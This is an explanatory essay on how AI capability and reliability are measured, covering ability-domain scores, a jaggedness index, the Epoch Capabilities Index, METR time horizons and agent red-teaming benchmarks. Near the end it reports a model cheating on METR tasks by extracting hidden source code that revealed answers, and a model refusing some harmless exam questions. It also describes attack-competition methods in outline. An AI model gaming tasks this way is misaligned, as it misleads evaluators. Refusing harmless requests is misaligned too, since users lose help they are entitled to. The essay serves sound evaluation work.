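A strict score also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as separate domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces an older list of human abilities that combines them as "long-term storage and retrieval". If the two formed one domain worth 20% of the total, GPT-5 would score 20% on it. Its ordinary average would still be 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 50% because no domain would have a score of zero.

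The reverse happens if the domains are split. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, which combines five narrower abilities. It scored zero on one of them, working out an unstated rule from feedback, which counts for one point out of 100 in the whole framework. Fourati shows that a weighted geometric mean of the five would reduce the 70% to 19%, and an unweighted one to about 5%. He takes this as evidence that the original scores are inflated, but it is at least as strong evidence that the result depends on how finely the list is divided, since almost any system will fail completely at something if the categories are narrow enough.

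Strict formulas are more useful when no score is close to zero. Fourati also tried his method on 17 benchmarks from a Google report, and Gemini 3 Pro's integrated score was 67%, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. The formula can still change which model comes first. GPT-5.1 has a higher average on those benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% against 42.3%). GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of finding items on a computer screen, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. That weakness matters to someone who wants an agent to operate a computer, but not to someone who wants help with mathematics.

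### Measuring unevenness directly

A low geometric mean may mean that a system is uneven or simply that it is bad at everything. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a jaggedness index, which measures only how uneven a system is compared with people. They first convert its score on each task into a z-score:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 2 means that the model scores two standard deviations above the average person, where the standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Morris and colleagues then clip each z at 3 and −3, so a vastly superhuman result counts as 3. The index is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. It is zero when the model has the same clipped z-score on every task, so a system that is equally bad at everything counts as perfectly smooth.

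They illustrate the method with the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the original ARC-AGI puzzles. People averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the competition (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 percentage points).

| Model | Mathematics | z | Puzzles | z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

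With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. By this measure the newer model is more capable and more even across the two tasks.

Morris and colleagues offer this as a simplified example, and two tasks are too few for a conclusion about either model. Suppose both models scored a z of −2 on a third task, such as counting objects in pictures. The index would then be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model more jagged. The comparison groups also differ. People who enter the competition are already good at mathematics, whereas the puzzle scores come from more ordinary adults, so Gemini's advantage in mathematics over the general public must be larger than the table shows.

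Clipping can also make a system seem more even when the gaps between its abilities have grown. For example, a model with a z of 6 in mathematics and 0 in vision has clipped scores of 3 and 0, which give an index of 1.5. If its successor reaches 10 in mathematics and 2 in vision, the gap grows from 6 to 8, but the clipped scores are 3 and 2, so the index falls to 0.5. Without some limit, one extraordinary result could dominate the index, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to something meaningful, such as the best 1% or 0.1% of people, or using a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extremes.

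A test's maximum score limits z even before any clipping. The maximum score on the competition is 15, so z cannot exceed 2.5. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that limit, so it had much more room to improve on the puzzles than in mathematics. Some of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may therefore reflect an easy test rather than a model with more even abilities.

### Why models that are good at one test are good at others

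Although a single system's abilities can be uneven, systems that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and called the common factor general intelligence, or g.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI, using complete results for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. He calculated the first principal component, the weighted total of scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human studies.

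Part of this is progress over time. A model from 2023 is worse at nearly everything than one from 2025, so scores on any two tests will seem related. Krakauer therefore subtracted from each score whatever the model's release date would predict, and the common factor still accounted for 77%. The common factor that remains could come from companies training their models on overlapping text, using similar methods, or trying to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Any of these can produce a common factor even if there is no single underlying ability that a developer could improve.

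The factor may be weakening. In a comparison of four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a change.

He also reports that, once the common factor is removed, most pairs of tests correlate negatively (−0.24 on average), which he sees as a sign of specialisation. But the average would be roughly that even without specialisation. The five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores adds up to nearly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The differences between pairs are better evidence of specialisation. With the factor removed, competition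 mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

A strong common factor can exist alongside a weakness that never goes away. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 75% and 90% in mathematics and 20%, 30% and 40% at counting objects. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one number is enough to rank the models. But the correlation doesn't show how well any model does at either task. Every model is much worse at counting than at mathematics, and the gap widens from 40 points to 50.

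### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this common factor. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index merges 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Companies rarely test all models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being useful once every leading model does well on them. The index handles both problems by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the method to chess ratings, which can rank two players who have never played each other.

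Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results, with a range of uncertainty for each. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

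For example, ARC-AGI and a machine-learning test called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated Claude Fable 5's capability at 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. For that estimate, the formula predicts about 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML.

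This works well for comparing models, but it hides the weaknesses they share. If every model does badly at counting objects, the fit assigns counting tests a high difficulty. A counting test and a test of research mathematics could both get a difficulty of 160, although most people would do well on the first and score nothing on the second. If only one model is bad at counting, the fit treats most of its shortfall as noise and lowers its estimated capability slightly. The index can therefore rise steadily for years while models still miscount objects.

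If people were added to the scale, they would score extremely well on some tests and extremely badly on others, so no single value of C could describe them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

### Six systems with nearly the same profile

If models share a common factor and the same weak spots, their ability profiles should have similar shapes at different heights. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, found this pattern in six models from Google and OpenAI. They had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability about 19,500 test questions required. They then used each model's right and wrong answers to estimate its level on eight abilities, where one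 point corresponds to one level of difficulty.

Averaged over the six models, the estimates ranged from 5.6 for factual knowledge to 0.3 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight), with language at 4.0 and planning at 2.0. The abilities therefore differed by more than five points, while the models' overall levels differed by only about one, from roughly 2.6 to 3.7. There were some exceptions to this shared pattern. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in planning, while the next best model reached 2.37, so it had largely overcome a weakness that the other five still had.

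Some of the similarity may come from the method. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in planning is as hard as level 4 in language. If planning questions are harder than their ratings suggest, all six models will look weak at planning. The raw results were also less uneven than the profiles. The models averaged 46% on questions involving object permanence and 59% on those involving factual knowledge, so much of the gap between the two abilities depends on the statistical model that separates them. Most of the questions were text, and the models had no tools or stored notes to help with planning or memory.

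Prunty and colleagues then combined the abilities into scores for 18 kinds of work, such as research and customer contact, using weights from 410 employees who said which abilities each activity needed. They used a generalised mean and varied its exponent, p, widely. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of models stayed in the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at every value of p tested for 17 of the 18 activities. A model that is better at everything scores higher under any formula, so the order can change only when each model is better at some abilities, as with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

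An AI model's ability profile differs much more from a person's than from another AI model's, so the choice of formula matters most when comparing AI with people, which is the purpose of an AGI score. Whether GPT-5 was 58% or 16% of the way to a well-educated adult depends on how much its missing memory should count. People who know what a particular job requires can decide that for the job, as the 410 employees did, but deciding it for intelligence in general requires first settling what general intelligence has to include.

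## How should tests reveal weaknesses that averages hide?

A test is more likely to expose a weakness if it repeats each question and reports the worst results separately from the average. In November 2026, the five best models on a set of easy questions got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. Neither figure measures what an attacker could make the models do. To expose that kind of vulnerability, a test also has to let an attacker adapt to the model.

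### What an average leaves out

Suppose two assistants each handle 99% of requests correctly. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other always fails at the same thing, such as reading handwritten dates. They have the same average, but the second is easier to work with because its user can learn to check the dates, while the first assistant's user has to check everything.

An average usually counts every mistake equally, so misspelling a name lowers the score as much as deleting a folder. Severe mistakes may also be too rare to show up in a test. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses, a test with 3,264 answers has a 72% chance of missing it. With a million uses a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

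An average on ordinary questions also says little about resistance to attackers, who choose their inputs.

### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, has 544 questions in 136 groups of four related versions. It covers 20 abilities, such as sorting a list, following an arrow and reading a chart. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

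If c of the six answers are correct, the probability that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers, and C(6, 4) is 15. A model that gets all six right scores 100%, and one that gets five right scores 5/15, or 33%. The score for a group is the product of its four probabilities. A single mistake among a group's 24 answers therefore cuts the group's score to 33%, even though 96% of the answers were right.

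| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Whole group right, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
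| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind in the last column. Some of that gap arises because small error rates add up over 16 answers. But if Astra's errors fell at random, it would get only 70% of groups entirely right (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because it makes nearly all its mistakes on the same dozen or so questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. Those are capability gaps that asking again won't fix. GPT-6.2 Sol answered slightly more questions correctly at least once, but it was less reliable on the ones it could answer.

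Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common error was misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers), followed by miscounting. These shares depend partly on how many pictures the exam contains, but only 58% of the questions include one, so wrong answers were at least about twice as common on those questions as on the others. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the errors by cause, and a second model agreed in 84% of cases.

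More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score for whole groups rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and similar tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Small changes to a question could also matter a lot. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that version, but only 11 in 324 on the other three combined.

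### The effect of choosing questions that models had failed

Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's questions by testing them on older models. They wrote an original question for each group and kept it only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variations and kept each one only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. The error rates are therefore probably much higher than they would be for a random selection of easy questions, and they don't measure how often everyday requests go wrong.

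Some of these failures were probably bad luck. A model with a 1% chance of getting any easy question wrong would fail at least once on about 394 of 10,000 questions if it tried each one four times. A researcher who kept only those 394 would seem to have found weak spots, but the model would get about 99% of them right on the next try. When later models do better than the ones used to choose the questions, part of the improvement may be only because the earlier models failed some of those questions by chance.

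The way questions were selected may also have affected the ranking. The exam included only questions that seven models answered incorrectly. Three of those models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the exam will test more of Google's and Anthropic's than of OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took four of the top six places, but Google's took the other two, so the effect can't have been overwhelming.

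The exam can also miss new weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues left out questions that all the older models answered correctly, so a later model could lose the ability to answer them without losing any points.

The selection of questions, by contrast, helped raise people's average accuracy, from 80.3% to 90.8%. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of them solved. Even then, all four people were right on only 63% of the remaining originals, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of being right four times out of four. The comparison is loose, because four different people answered once each, with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. But the exam gives no reason to think that people are more consistent than the best models on these questions. It measures models against perfect reliability, which matters for automation, rather than against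 human reliability.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate from the time people needed. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file, as of October 2026:

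| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

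The 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the choice between them can change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. These estimates are very uncertain (Opus 4.6's 50% horizon could be from 5 to 61 hours), so the reversal may not be real.

To see what the gap means, it helps to write out the curve:

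success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, t₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8. By this formula, it would complete 90% of tasks that take a person about 68 minutes and 99% of tasks that take about 3 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 3-minute figure is also doubtful because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The real success curve is therefore nearly flat over that range, while the formula's curve slopes down. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold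 increases.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time on average. That average can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, its average would be 50%, but it would succeed at least once in four tries on 65% of the tasks and all four times on 35%. A user who can recognise failures could get close to the 65% by rerunning failed tasks, while a user who can't recognise them wouldn't know which results to trust.

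METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still four to ten times shorter, the 80% horizon would be 4 to 10 hours.

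The update also included work that is hard to grade automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based only on software tasks with clear answers wouldn't reveal either weakness.

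Cheating can make a time horizon almost meaningless. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 129 days. METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

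### Why security tests age differently

An attack success rate can become out of date even if the model doesn't change, because attackers may have found new attacks that work. This differs from a skill like counting the mugs in a picture, which the same model can still do a year later. A fixed collection of attacks measures resistance only to the attacks people had thought of when it was compiled.

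The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan built from its spring 2025 competition, was a useful test of Anthropic's models for about a year. Its replacement, built from newer attacks, again showed differences between models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. A developer that kept reporting the old benchmark could have claimed near-perfect resistance without testing its models against recent attacks.

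Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the Arena competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models, to keep their test current. But if attacks succeed less often in the next round, the cause could be better models, harder scenarios or less skilled attackers. Including one unchanged older model in every round would help separate these explanations. If attacks on that model also succeeded less often, the scenarios or the attackers would be the more likely cause.

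Attack collections and Humanity's First Exam have a similar bias. To turn the competition into a benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. Choosing inputs known to work makes sense for a security test because real attackers do the same. But a model released later faces only attacks that people wrote for other models, so the benchmark will probably make it look safer than it is.

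An attack success rate should therefore come with a description of the attacker. In the Arena, attackers knew a lot about their target but couldn't see full descriptions of the agent's tools or send a second message after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this kind. That seems too strong, because a better attacker can succeed more often under similar rules. In a copy of the Arena, for example, OpenAI's trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than human attackers had.

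The report should also explain what counts as an attempt. The Arena's participants tried 271,588 attacks but, after seeing how the agent responded, submitted only 67,634 for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Successes kept coming at about the same rate throughout the competition, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

No single test covers all of this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first openly available model, has separate sections on Gray Swan's automated attacker, the Arena and a public contest with rewards for successful attacks. Keeping them separate lets readers see whether a model resists familiar attacks but not new ones.

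### A sample report for one model

Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is one of the few recent models with published results of every kind needed here.

| Measure | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak ability | 65% on Epoch AI's regular staff tasks | Among the leading models in October |
| Easy questions, one try | 85.7% | No tools, maximum reasoning |
| Consistency | 49.7% | All 16 answers right for a group of easy questions |
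| Floor | 30.5% | The same, for the weakest category (vision) |
| Attack success, fixed attacks | 0.1% for one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Existing attacks, extra safeguards on |
| Attack success, adaptive attacker | 12.8% of attempts; at least one success in 36 of 40 scenarios | 200 attempts per scenario by an attacker that had practised on them, with detectors on |

The 65% is an average over many kinds of work, so Fable 5.1 probably scores higher on the kind it does best. METR's data file had no time horizon for Fable 5.1 in early October.

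A manager could conclude from this table that Fable 5.1 is worth trying for office work that somebody checks. She shouldn't let it read measurements from photographs unsupervised. Whether it can safely read strangers' messages depends on what else it can do and how determined an attacker is likely to be. The two single-attempt attack success rates differ by a factor of more than 100, so a report that gave only one would be badly misleading. The jaggedness index could summarise how uneven the model is, but it wouldn't show that vision is the problem.

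Fable 5.1 refused to answer 1.9% of the time on the exam, although the questions were harmless. If refusals and other missing answers counted as correct, its consistency score would be 54.7% instead of 49.7%. The attack success rates are for the whole system, including an older model that handles some requests.

### What a claim of progress should state

Anyone who claims that a new model is closer to AGI should say which abilities they are counting and report the lowest scores as well as the average. They should run the old and new models on the same test in the same setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depends heavily on whether it has OpenAI's memory features. They should also say how often the model has to succeed and how people do under the same conditions. For the exam, the same person would have to answer all four questions in a group four times each. The people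 who took it answered only one question from each group, once. If the claim covers safe use, they should also report an attack success rate and describe the attacker.

Claude Fable 5.2 got every question right in 73.7% of question groups, up from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, when both answered the same 544 questions without tools and with maximum reasoning. In vision, the weakest category for both models, the share rose from 30.5% to 62.4%. This is strong evidence of progress on easy questions, including in vision, but not evidence about long tasks or resistance to attack.

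It also shows why a known weakness doesn't prove that progress has stopped. Vision was still Fable 5.2's weakest category, but its vision score had doubled in about two months. The share of errors that come from vision doesn't show whether vision has improved, either. If a model's errors fell from 1,000 to 100 and vision still caused 73% of them, visual errors would have fallen from 730 to 73. Stagnation would be better supported if the weakest category's score stayed the same on the same questions over several releases, even though developers were trying to raise it.

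A record score doesn't prove generality. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong found that neither did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it sets for an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. High scores, even on a model's weakest abilities, in tests that outsiders wrote after its training ended would be more convincing evidence of generality.
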